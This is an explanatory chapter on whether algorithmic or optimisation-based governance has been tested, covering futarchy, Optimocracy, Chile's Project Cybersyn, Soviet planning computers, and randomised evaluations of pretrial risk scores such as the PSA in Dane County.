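# Algorithms in government decisions, and whether optimisation-based governance has been tested

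## What optimisation-based governance would mean

Optimisation-based governance is government in which a system chooses public actions to raise a stated outcome and adjusts them as results come in. The outcome might be the share of refugees in work, the number of infections caught at a border or a country's median income. An early attempt was Project Cybersyn, through which Chile's government tried to guide its economy by computer between 1971 and 1973.

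Governments use algorithms for many decisions. Judges see computed scores before they rule on bail, police departments send patrols where software predicts crime, and welfare agencies use automated checks to raise debts and flag fraud. Whether any of these uses has tested optimisation-based governance depends on what the program does, because programs that look alike can do very different jobs.

### Rules, predictions and choices

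Suppose a city health department has thirty restaurants to watch but only enough inspectors for ten visits a year. It wants fewer people to fall ill.

The department could write a rule, such as "visit any restaurant that draws three complaints". A computer can apply the rule faster and more evenly than a clerk, but it doesn't estimate anything. Officials made the choice when they wrote the rule. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that agencies without a predictive model commonly work this way, sorting people into priority categories. So a new algorithm usually has to do better than an old rule or an official's judgement, since those are the realistic alternatives.

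Or the department could train a model on past records to predict how many people each restaurant will make ill next year. The prediction, called a risk score, is an estimate of E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome *Y* given what the department knows about the restaurant, *X*. Someone must still decide how to act on the score. Typically, the department would inspect every restaurant that scores above a cut-off *t*, set high enough that the inspectors can keep up.

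An optimising system estimates what each available action would do, and picks among the actions. With a budget included, its task is:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}[Y(\pi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(\pi) \le B$$

Here π is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each case from its features. Π is the set of policies the system may choose from, *Y*(π) is the outcome that would follow from acting on π, and *B* is the budget. The system chooses the policy with the best expected outcome among those that fit within the budget. The budget is a constraint, meaning a limit the system must respect while pursuing its objective. A legal quota would be another constraint.

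The solution is simple if the only options are to visit or not to visit. Let *Y*(1) be the outcome with a visit and *Y*(0) the outcome without one. With no budget limit, the department should visit every restaurant where the expected difference, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*], is an improvement. If all visits cost the same and the budget covers only a third of the restaurants, it should visit the third with the largest expected improvement. These may not be the restaurants with the highest risk, as some invented numbers show.

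| Restaurants | Illnesses per restaurant without a visit | Illnesses with a visit | Illnesses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten old kitchens with failing drains | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Ten new kitchens with untrained staff | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Ten chain outlets with their own auditors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Even with perfect predictions, all ten visits would go to the old kitchens and prevent only ten illnesses. Ten visits to the new kitchens would prevent fifty, because an inspector can teach the staff there to use a fridge but cannot rebuild the old kitchens' drains.

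If the department closed kitchens instead of visiting them, it would prevent every illness those kitchens would have caused. The effect of closing a kitchen would then equal its risk, and the old kitchens would rightly come first. Predicting risk is enough when the effect of the action is already known, but for many public programmes nobody knows the effect very well. Many American cities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people should get scarce housing support. It assesses how vulnerable a person is, and Liu and colleagues stress that this is a different task from estimating how much a given level of housing support would help that person.

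A city might reply that it wants to house the most vulnerable people even if others would gain more. This is a legitimate aim, and in the formula it is a different objective. Liu and colleagues accept it and ask only that agencies state and debate it.

The "prevented" column is also much harder to fill in than the first one, because nobody can observe the same restaurant in the same year both with and without a visit. Someone has to estimate the counterfactual, which is the outcome under the decision not taken. Past records may not help much. If inspectors have visited the old kitchens every year, the department has no unvisited old kitchens to compare them with. A model that ignores past visits will also estimate the risk under the old inspection routine instead of the risk without inspection, so its predictions will be wrong when the routine changes. A system meant to correct itself therefore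 has to vary its actions somewhat, including by sending inspectors to some restaurants it ranks low, because otherwise it will have no data showing whether the ranking is wrong.

### Six questions for each case

The same questions apply to every system in the chapters that follow.

- What is the objective? A program can only pursue something that someone measures, and the measure is often a proxy, a quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Many American healthcare systems pick patients for extra care by predicted medical cost, because billing records contain costs. But a sick person who cannot get to a doctor may cost very little.
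- Does the system predict an event or choose an action? A score with a cut-off belongs with prediction, even if the action follows automatically.
- Must a person approve each decision? If an official may accept or reject the output before anything happens, the system is advisory. Officials do reject such advice. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, software suggested the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, and caseworkers largely ignored it.
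- Does it learn from its own results? Choosing well once, from old data, meets only half of the definition of optimisation-based governance.
- How wide a range of policy can it change? This is the set Π in the formula. A program that times traffic lights and one that sets tax rates could use the same mathematics, and success at the first would be weak evidence about the second.
- Did anyone test its effect against a comparison?

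The last question is whether these systems improve outcomes, which their accuracy does not establish. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are likely to leave school early, but an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on how pupils fared. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points under an advising scheme that drew on student data. The trial tested the whole scheme, including the advisers, so its results do not show how much of the gain came from the predictions.

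### What a trial can measure

A randomised controlled trial assigns the new treatment by chance. The health department could use the new method in half its districts, chosen by lot, and keep the old method in the rest. Because the choice would not depend on anything about the districts, the two groups should differ, apart from luck, only in the method, and the districts that kept the old one would serve as the counterfactual. Drawing lots among individual restaurants would be more likely to understate the effect, because a visit to one kitchen might prompt the kitchen next door to clean up.

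Weaker study designs need stronger assumptions. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same period. Comparing similar cases that were treated differently works only if the records contain every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Liu and colleagues note that this condition can fail when, for example, a judge or caseworker reacts to a person's demeanour, which no database holds.

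Trials of advisory systems have a further complication, because people can disregard the advice. In the jobseeker example, suppose (the numbers are invented) that good advice raises the chance of finding work by 10 percentage points when a caseworker follows it, and that caseworkers follow it one time in ten. Comparing everyone assigned to the tool with everyone assigned to ordinary service then gives a difference of 1 point. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not anyone followed the assignment. Looking only at the cases where the caseworker followed the advice could mislead, because caseworkers may follow it mainly for clients who would have found work anyway. The comparison would no longer be between groups chosen by lottery.

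The intention-to-treat effect measures what happens when an agency introduces the tool, which is what a minister would want to know. It is a poor guide to the quality of the advice, because a result near zero can mean either that the advice was bad or that officials ignored it. Distinguishing the two requires data on how often officials complied. The same caution applies to the Swiss trial of an algorithm for placing refugees.

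### Futarchy

Some people have proposed going much further than advising caseworkers. The economist Robin Hanson's *Futarchy* describes a form of government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets determine the policies. He recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026) that he first posted the idea in April 1996.

Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which could start from gross domestic product and add things like health, leisure and the state of the environment. Suppose someone then proposes a bill to expand a port. Traders buy and sell an asset that will pay out some years later according to the welfare measure. They trade it in two markets, one where trades stand only if the bill passes and another where they stand only if it fails. If the asset trades at 104 in the first market and 101 in the second, traders expect the country to do better with the expansion,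 so the bill becomes law. The second market cancels its trades and returns the money, and the first pays out once officials have measured welfare.

Futarchy closely fits the definition of optimisation-based governance, although it chooses policies through a market and does not need clever software. Its objective is explicit, nobody has to approve each decision, and it could cover all areas of policy. Mistakes can be corrected because traders who judge policies badly lose money and influence over prices, and because anyone may propose a repeal.

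Hanson argues that countries often adopt harmful policies that informed people opposed at the time, and that markets reward those people for speaking up, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. He cites betting markets that forecast Hewlett Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts did. This is decent evidence that markets can pool information, but printer sales are known within months and nobody disputes the count. Forecasting national welfare years from now, under a law that may never pass, is much harder.

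There is also a technical problem, which Hanson himself discusses in *Decision Selection Bias*. A decision-maker needs to know what a decision would cause, but the markets estimate what will happen *if* the decision is made, and these can differ. For example, parliament might be willing to pass a bank rescue only in a financial crisis. Traders would then put a low price on welfare given a rescue, even if the rescue would help, because a rescue would mean there was a crisis. This is the restaurant problem again, with traders in place of a model. A government could break the link between the decision and the bad news by deciding some proposals by lottery and cancelling the bets on all the others, but it would then have to enact some laws at random.

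To test futarchy, a government would have to fix a welfare measure, commit in advance to following the market on some class of decisions, and compare the results with those of its ordinary procedure. Internal forecasting markets do not meet these conditions. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* lists the CIA and British government intelligence analysts among those who have experimented with them, all on a small scale, but those markets produced forecasts without binding anyone to a policy.

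Trials of the real mechanism have begun outside government. In a 2026 Cato Institute interview, *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that some cryptocurrency firms now use it for basic governance decisions such as budgets and changes of leadership. No publicly documented government test is known. The notes to his interview on the podcast Crazy Wisdom mention "a quiet adoption by a government agency in India", but they include neither the agency's name nor any result, so this is only a lead. Hanson attributes the lack of government tests to the risk that a new way of governing poses to the positions of the people in charge. He wants small trials first, with larger ones only if those work.

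### Optimocracy

Mike P. Sinn's *Optimocracy* (2026) would leave legislatures as they are but change legislators' incentives. Sinn proposes to use statistical analysis of the policies that thousands of cities, states and countries have tried over the decades to identify those that lead to above-average median income and healthy life years, and to publish a recommendation before every major vote. An algorithm would then track how each politician votes and direct campaign money to those who follow the recommendations most closely. The money would flow through a SuperPAC, an American political committee that may spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

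Politicians would still make the decisions, so the system would be formally advisory, but they would face a financial penalty for ignoring its advice. The algorithm would act by itself only when allocating campaign funds.

Its weakest point is probably the inference from history. Sinn treats the variation between jurisdictions as a natural experiment, but governments do not adopt policies at random. For example, rich countries can afford generous parental leave, so anyone who simply compared countries would attribute some effects of wealth to the leave. Statistical methods can reduce this bias, but they depend on the same assumptions about unrecorded causes that are a problem in studies of caseworkers.

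A later version of *Optimocracy* projects that average income would reach $1.16 million after 20 years, against $20,500 on the present path. For that to happen, incomes would have to grow about 22 per cent a year faster than they otherwise would for two decades. China's economy grew at around 10 per cent a year in its best decades. The projection is a model's output and should carry very little weight as evidence that the scheme would work.

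A fair test would have to separate the claim that the recommendations work from the claim that the money changes votes. Researchers could test the first claim by publishing the recommendations in advance, randomly choosing which willing jurisdictions adopt them first, and then comparing income and health. No government is known to have run such a test. They could test the second claim by randomly choosing which legislators the funding scheme covers, and a private committee could do this without a government's involvement.

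## Chile's computer-guided economy, 1971 to 1973

Hanson's and Sinn's schemes are still proposals, but Chile's government did start building a computer system to manage industry. Eden Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) traces the system, Project Cybersyn, to July 1971, when Fernando Flores wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer for help. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president the year before, was nationalising companies faster than the state could learn to run them. Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held a senior post at CORFO, the state development agency in charge of these companies. Beer worked in management cybernetics, which applies the study of feedback and control to organisations. He arrived in Santiago that November and designed the system with a small Chilean team.

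The government wanted factories to produce more, and Beer wrote in October 1972 that the target was "to make Chilean industry fully effective in one year". A program cannot calculate that, and no part of Cybersyn had a quantity to maximise. Its working goal was to keep each factory's figures within normal limits and to flag any that strayed. This followed from Beer's model for a well-run organisation, the human nervous system, which keeps the body stable without conscious attention to every organ.

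### How an alert was to travel

The project had four parts: a communications network, a monitoring program, an economic simulator and an operations room. The team could use only one mainframe computer, so the network, Cybernet, linked the factories to it by telex, a system of machines that exchange typed messages. According to *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's book, the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage. Each firm could send its figures once a day.

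The monitoring program, Cyberstride, checked those figures, discarding normal readings and flagging unusual ones. Engineers visited each plant, picked about five important indicators and set an acceptable range for each. Typical indicators were raw materials used, energy consumed and the share of workers absent, which the team took as a measure of "social unease".

It also estimated what kind of change an odd reading might be, using Bayesian forecasting, a method that keeps several explanations open and shifts probability between them as data arrive. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a cement works usually makes 100 tonnes a day and one day makes 90. Past experience says that nine such dips in ten are over by the next day, and one in ten is a lasting fall. The next day's figure is again 90, a reading with a probability of 0.8 if the fall is lasting and 0.05 if output has gone back to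 normal. The probability of a lasting fall is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

A third day at 90 would raise it to about 0.97. Cyberstride thus learned in the limited sense that it updated its forecasts of cement output from new data, but it had no way to learn which government action would restore that output.

In Beer's design, an alert went first to the factory's manager alone, who had a fixed time to deal with it. If the figure was still abnormal after that, the Cyberstride staff told the committee for that industry, and then CORFO's general management. Senior officials would meet in the operations room for the hardest problems. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom", because a longer limit left a factory more independent.

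Medina's *How to manage a national economy* describes what the officials would have seen there. An assistant behind the wall stuck a label on a panel, in a green, yellow or red block according to the level the alert had reached. The label gave the firm's name, the abnormal indicator and an arrow showing whether it was rising or falling. It did not propose a remedy, so the officials had to work one out from the other screens and their own knowledge.

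The simulator, CHECO, would have come closer to helping officials choose policies. It was a model of the Chilean economy in which they could try out a policy before adopting it. They would still have had to think of the policies and pick one, but with an estimate of what each would do.

### What worked, and how late the figures were

The telex network was the only part that the government used regularly. By May 1973 the system covered 26.7 per cent of nationalised firms "to some degree", and these firms brought in half of the sector's revenue. These are the government's own figures, from Allende's address to Congress, and they do not show how many of the firms reported reliably.

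Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972 and later ran on real factory data, but slowly. Delays on the first mainframe exceeded 48 hours, and the team moved to a less busy machine. *Beer's ideas*, an essay on his cybernetics, quotes the story of a cement-factory manager who saw a coal shortage coming and went to the mine to deal with it. Cybersyn's warning reached him several days later. Managers had little reason to keep sending figures when the information they got back was out of date, and the project team had to keep reminding them. At MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances, work on the system stopped when the manager who supported it left.

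The same delay mattered much less to the government. Before Cybersyn, officials waited about six months for economic statistics. From late 1972, CORFO staff compiled a daily report for the presidential palace from telexed data that were several days old. Officials could now see how the country's industry had done the previous week, but the data still arrived too late to help a factory that was running out of coal.

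The time limits on alerts seem never to have worked as Beer intended. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programming team, told Medina that his office ran the numbers each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the managers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022) draw on Medina's later book, cites a different account, in which the staff alerted the firm, the telex room and the project's director at the same time. In both accounts, the centre knew immediately.

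CHECO never got beyond experiments. The team tested it on national statistics and got poor results, which they blamed on old data. Shalizi found no mention in Medina's book of any official consulting it.

Most people remember Cybersyn for its operations room, which had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests. The screens showed slides, and graphic designers drew every chart on them by hand. When Allende tried the prototype on 31 December 1972, the summer heat had disrupted the electronics and the projectors showed the wrong slides. He nonetheless asked on 8 September 1973 for the team to move the room to his palace. The armed forces overthrew him three days later and then dismantled the room.

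### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners stopped work to bring down the government, and shopkeepers and professional associations joined them. Flores set up a command centre with some 20 telex machines. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used it to find out which roads were open, where fuel and raw materials had run short, and which trucks they could still send. A CORFO energy official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike.

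Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. Shalizi largely agrees that it bought time, but he points out that the work did not use Cyberstride and that telegrams would have done as well. The strike ended in a political compromise when Allende brought three senior officers into his cabinet. The evidence for the network's importance comes mostly from the memories of people who ran it, and no one can know how the government would have fared with telephones. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials could again locate their vehicles but could not stop opponents from attacking them.

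There is even less evidence on whether Cybersyn raised production, its purpose. Medina reports no comparison between firms inside and outside the system, and one would have been hard to interpret. Going by the government's figures, firms inside had on average nearly three times the revenue of those outside, so the two groups differed from the start. Inflation, shortages and strikes were also disrupting the whole economy. Beer later wrote that the team's model "could not adequately represent changes that had come about during Allende's term".

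### Was it government by algorithm?

Cybersyn's software selected which figures people would look at, using ranges that engineers had set, and people decided everything after that. Histories of government by algorithm often include Cybersyn as an early example, but it fits poorly because the software chose no policy. *Beer's ideas* also credits the central computer with helping factories to set production goals and use resources well, but none of the four parts that Medina describes had that job. Shalizi compares the system to a modern dashboard and seems right to say it was "in no sense a planning system".

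Even a tool that only directs attention can shift power, and people argued at the time about whether this one would centralise it. Allende had told Beer that the system must be decentralising and open to workers' participation. Beer believed that it was, since Santiago would never contact a factory that solved its own problems. The Chilean opposition saw it as a surveillance machine. One news magazine ran an article on Mr Beer's "big brother", and critics in the British magazine *New Scientist* also found the system too centralised. Some later writers have also seen it as centralising. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) describes the project's purpose as letting "powerful men" make decisions about production, labour and transport.

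Both sides could find support in the design, which gave the factory the first chance to act and the centre the final decision. In practice, the critics had a stronger case on one point, because the factories' grace period was only a procedure, and the staff did not follow it. Workers also gained little. An engineer quoted in *Cybernetics and planned economies* (2018) called the modelling of factories "top down" and said it did not involve talking to the man at the spinning machine. Most workers never knew the system existed. But Cybersyn had far less power than people who feared total control believed, since the ministry could learn of a coal shortage after the manager had already fixed it.

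Beer was also unhappy with the outcome. In April 1973 he warned that if officials adopted his tools piecemeal, they would get "an old system of government with some new tools", which fairly describes what Chile had by then.

### The Soviet plans to compute an optimum

Soviet mathematicians had gone further on paper. Leonid Kantorovich pioneered linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources when every relationship is proportional, so that twice the output takes twice the inputs. In its standard form the problem is:

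$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; c^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b$$

The list *x* gives the amount of each product to make, *c* the value of one unit of each, *A* the inputs each unit needs, and *b* the inputs available. For example, a factory might have 100 tonnes of steel and 70 weeks of labour. A tractor needs 2 tonnes and 1 week and is worth 3 points, while a pump needs 1 tonne and 1 week and is worth 2. Making only tractors uses up the steel after 50 and yields 150 points. Making only pumps uses up the labour after 70 and yields 140. The best plan is 30 tractors and 40 pumps, which yields 170. Cyberstride could not have produced this plan, although it could have alerted the factory to a fall in steel deliveries.

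The method also puts a value on each input. With one more tonne of steel, the factory could make one more tractor and one fewer pump, and gain 1 point, so a tonne of steel is worth 1 point to it. This value depends on scarcity, which fitted badly with the Marxist doctrine that value comes from labour. *Programming the USSR* (Boldyrev and Düppe, 2020) describes how Kantorovich's wish to apply his method to the whole economy brought him into conflict with the Marxist economists who ran national institutions. He gradually won official acceptance, then a Lenin Prize in 1965 and a Nobel Prize in 1975, but the state never let his equations determine the national plan.

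A national plan would have needed accurate figures from every factory and a network to carry them. In 1961, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, a group of Soviet scientists proposed a chain of computer centres that would process economic data and suggest ways to optimise the economy. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov developed the most ambitious version, the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. State planners would still have made the decisions, using computer models to make them faster, so even OGAS was closer to an advisory system than to an automatic government.

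Soviet factories had learned to meet their targets in wasteful ways, for example by making products heavier. The reforms of 1965 tried to fix this by judging firms on profit and sales. Pikhorovich (2022), in *Glushkov and His Ideas*, contrasts these reforms with OGAS, Glushkov's competing plan, and presents better computing as the option the Soviet Union passed up. Better computing might have helped, but a program set to maximise tonnes would also favour heavy products, so the planners would have needed better objectives too.

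On 1 October 1970, Glushkov asked the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, to fund the national computer network. The two leaders he was counting on, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were away. In their absence, according to The Calvert Journal, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, forced through a counterproposal. Garbuzov argued that computers could already switch the lights in hen houses on and off without a national network. BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) reports a rumour that he really feared losing power to the Central Statistical Agency, which stood to gain from the project. This fits the broader argument in Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that Soviet network projects failed because self-interested institutions competed without restraint.

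Technical limits and cost may also have mattered. Glushkov was asking for a very large sum and promised that the system would pay for itself five times over in fifteen years, which nobody could check without building it. In 1971 the Party Congress approved only local information systems, and Glushkov spent the rest of his life pressing for a national one.

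## Risk scores for bail and sentencing

Researchers have compared results with and without the risk scores that American courts use, in some places by randomised trial, whereas nobody measured whether Cybersyn raised production.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or another court officer decides how the person will wait for trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which requires the person to deposit money with the court before leaving jail. The law presumes the person is innocent, so the officer has to weigh the chance that they will miss a hearing or commit a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who would have done neither.

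### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) turns nine facts about an arrested person into three scores. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions use it. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts, lists the facts as the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, any earlier convictions for misdemeanours, felonies or violent crimes, any hearings missed in the past two years or before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not among them.

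The scores estimate how likely a person is to fail to appear in court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. Arrest is an imperfect proxy for crime, since police miss many offenders and arrest some innocent people.

Statisticians used past cases to assign each fact a fixed number of points. In an invented example, police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one hearing last year. The points below follow the weights in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021).

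| Fact | Points for missed hearings | Points for new crime | Points for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed hearing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |

A fixed scale converts these totals into scores. Four points for missed hearings give a score of 4 out of 6, and seven points for new crime give 5 out of 6. The violence total produces only a yes-or-no flag, which requires four points, and he has too few to be flagged.

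A local rule, the Decision Making Framework, then turns the scores into a recommendation. Under a slightly simplified version of Dane County's rule at the time, the recommendation was a signature bond if both six-point scores were below 5 and there was no violence flag or serious violent charge. Otherwise it was cash bail. The shoplifter scored 5 for new crime, so the recommendation is cash bail. If he were a year older, he would have two fewer points and a score of 4, and the recommendation would be a signature bond.

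The PSA does not estimate how cash bail would affect a defendant's behaviour, so it predicts an event rather than choosing an action. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), judges may accept, modify or ignore its recommendation. The Associated Press (2019) described a Dane County hearing for a man accused of punching a woman and taking her phone when she called the police. The lawyers argued over cash bail, and the officer in charge of the hearing called it "a close call" before following the PSA and ordering a signature bond.

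### The Dane County trial

The county became interested in risk scores partly because it worried about racial disparities. It hoped the PSA would reduce new crime, missed hearings, days in jail before trial and unequal treatment, or at least some of these. In 2017 it agreed to test this with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School.

A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the PSA went into the file, so the assignment was close to random. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner (the county's title for the officer at first hearings) and the lawyers on both sides saw the PSA in half of the cases, and none of them saw it in the rest. The researchers then tracked the defendants for two years.

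Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. These were their decisions for people with a new-crime score of 5:

| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the PSA | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Without the PSA | 58% | 19% | 23% |

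The share of people given signature bonds fell by 13 percentage points, and nearly all of those affected got low cash bail instead. But new criminal activity followed in 28 per cent of all cases with the PSA and 27 per cent of those without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparity also did not change significantly. The PSA did no measurable harm, but it produced none of the improvements the county had hoped for.

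In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, around 40 per cent of the total, so the whole trial had roughly 4,700. With that many cases, the margin of error on the difference in new crime is about 2.5 percentage points either way. A null result from the trial therefore makes a large fall in new crime very unlikely, but the trial could have missed a fall of about one percentage point.

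The PSA's points were fixed and did not change in response to any of these results. Because the same facts always led to the same recommendation, the trial produced no data on how a different recommendation would have worked for the same kind of person. In 2021, Ben-Michael and colleagues had still tried to design better rules from the interim data. They accepted a change only if it would do no worse than the existing rule under the least favourable assumptions that fitted the data. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the bail recommendation.

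The Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that the PSA would be available at first hearings for defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The county, too, did not wait for the final results, which came four years later.

### Why new crime did not fall

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missed hearings missed only modestly more hearings than those with low scores. The pattern was similar for new crime and violence.

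Studies elsewhere have found somewhat better predictions. Researchers often judge such tools by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) discuss in *Man and Machine* found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA, which is useful but leaves many mistakes.

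The rates could also be similar because the PSA ranked everyone correctly but cash bail made high-scoring people behave better. But the researchers' other explanation is that cash bail has little effect on behaviour. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of arrested people, who would offend or miss a hearing if given a signature bond but not if given cash bail.

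In 1,000 hearings, this means about 50 people whose behaviour depends on the decision. A commissioner who could identify all of them and gave cash bail only to them could alter at most about 50 outcomes. The realistic gain is smaller, because the judge in the interim data already imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases. Even if chosen at random, those cases would have included 12 or 13 of the 50 people.

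A perfect risk score would not identify the defendants to whom cash bail would make a difference. Suppose that 280 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. The score would flag all 280, but cash bail would make no difference to 230 of them.

The PSA also changed few decisions. In the interim data, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 56 more cases per 1,000 when the judge saw it. If the bail decision changes the outcome for 5 per cent of those people, the PSA altered about three outcomes per 1,000. The trial could not have detected an effect that small, even if every change had been an improvement.

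The 5 per cent figure is an estimate that depends on statistical assumptions. If it is roughly right, the county could probably use cash bail less without many more crimes or missed hearings. But for people with a new-crime score of 5, the PSA pushed commissioners towards using it more.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The trial tested the score as advice to a human. It is harder to tell how the score would do if it made the decision itself, because judging a decision requires knowing what the person would have done on a signature bond. The records show this only for people who got one. Of the people who got cash bail, some stayed in jail and others paid and left under different conditions. Comparing them with similar people who got signature bonds does not solve this, since the judge may have reacted to something unrecorded. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

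Ben-Michael and colleagues use the trial's random assignment to get round it. Call cash bail needless if the person would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Everyone who would have had no new arrest gets either needless bail or a signature bond, so

$$P(\text{needless bail}) + P(\text{signature bond, no arrest}) = P(\text{no arrest if given a signature bond})$$

The number of people who would have no new arrest if given a signature bond is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because they were formed at random. Suppose it is 750 in 1,000. If 580 people in the group without the PSA got a signature bond and had no new arrest, then the other 170 got needless bail. If the figure with the PSA is 570, then 180 did. The PSA would have added 10 cases of needless bail per 1,000 people, and the difference would still be 10 if the unknown total were 700 or 800.

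By this method, the PSA made no clear difference to how often the judge was wrong, counting as errors both needless bail and signature bonds that ended in a new arrest. The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the judge the PSA would help, and found it worth showing only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. A court that followed this rule would avoid about one mistake per 100 cases.

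No hearing left the decision to the score alone, so the method gives only a range when comparing the score with the judge. The records show whether cash bail would have been needless when the judge gave a signature bond against the score's recommendation, but not whether it was needless when the judge imposed it against a recommendation of a signature bond. For those cases, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results. Even under the assumption most favourable to the score, following it alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions did. There was no clear difference in how many people would have been released and then arrested again.

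The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in April 2024, and gave it the same nine facts that the PSA uses. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and imposed more needless bail. It is far weaker than current models, so this result is a poor guide to what a language model could do today. A newer model would still have little to work with if it got only those nine facts.

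The researchers conclude that replacing the judge with either algorithm would make decisions worse. For the PSA, this depends partly on how bad one considers each type of mistake. The judge was clearly better for anyone who considers needless bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new arrest. For someone who considers them equally bad, the overall result is inconclusive. The researchers tried weights from one-hundredth to 100, and none clearly favoured the PSA.

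They also describe their results as an illustration of the method, because the data were interim. The data came from hearings before a single judge, who may have been better or worse than most. The method also assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. In the hearing that the Associated Press described, the commissioner said in front of the defendant that he was following the PSA, though this seems unlikely to have changed the man's behaviour much.

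### Judges with other goals in Virginia, and a brief effect in Texas

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that incarceration did not fall and public safety did not detectably improve.

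In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation of no jail, who should otherwise have been nearly identical. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. To measure the overall effect, the researchers compared changes over time among offenders who were eligible for scoring and those who were not. Sentences had become shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, and these changes cancelled out. Judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations of no jail, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

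This result probably arose because the judges had a goal besides reducing reoffending. Bail's weak effect on behaviour cannot explain it, because incarceration in Virginia did reduce reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, but the tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Virginia's judges were maximising a different objective from the tool's designers, so their departures from its advice were not necessarily errors of prediction.

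The scores reduced average sentences for people convicted of sex offences, even though the state had changed its guidelines to permit longer sentences for high-risk offenders. In interviews, many judges said they face more trouble for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges some political protection if they were lenient. This is only a guess, but if it is right, an advisory tool can change decisions without giving judges any new information.

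In Travis County, Texas, officials switched to a different pretrial tool overnight, on 14 January 2013. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people who entered jail just before and just after that date. Release without payment rose by 6.5 per cent and detention fell by 8.5 per cent. Neither effect lasted longer than two months, which a six-week evaluation would have missed. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there was weak evidence that nonviolent crime did. This design is less reliable than a lottery, but Sloan and colleagues argued in their 2018 working paper that the comparison was fair, because the county had not advertised the date and the people arrested before and after it were similar.

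### COMPAS and the dispute over fairness

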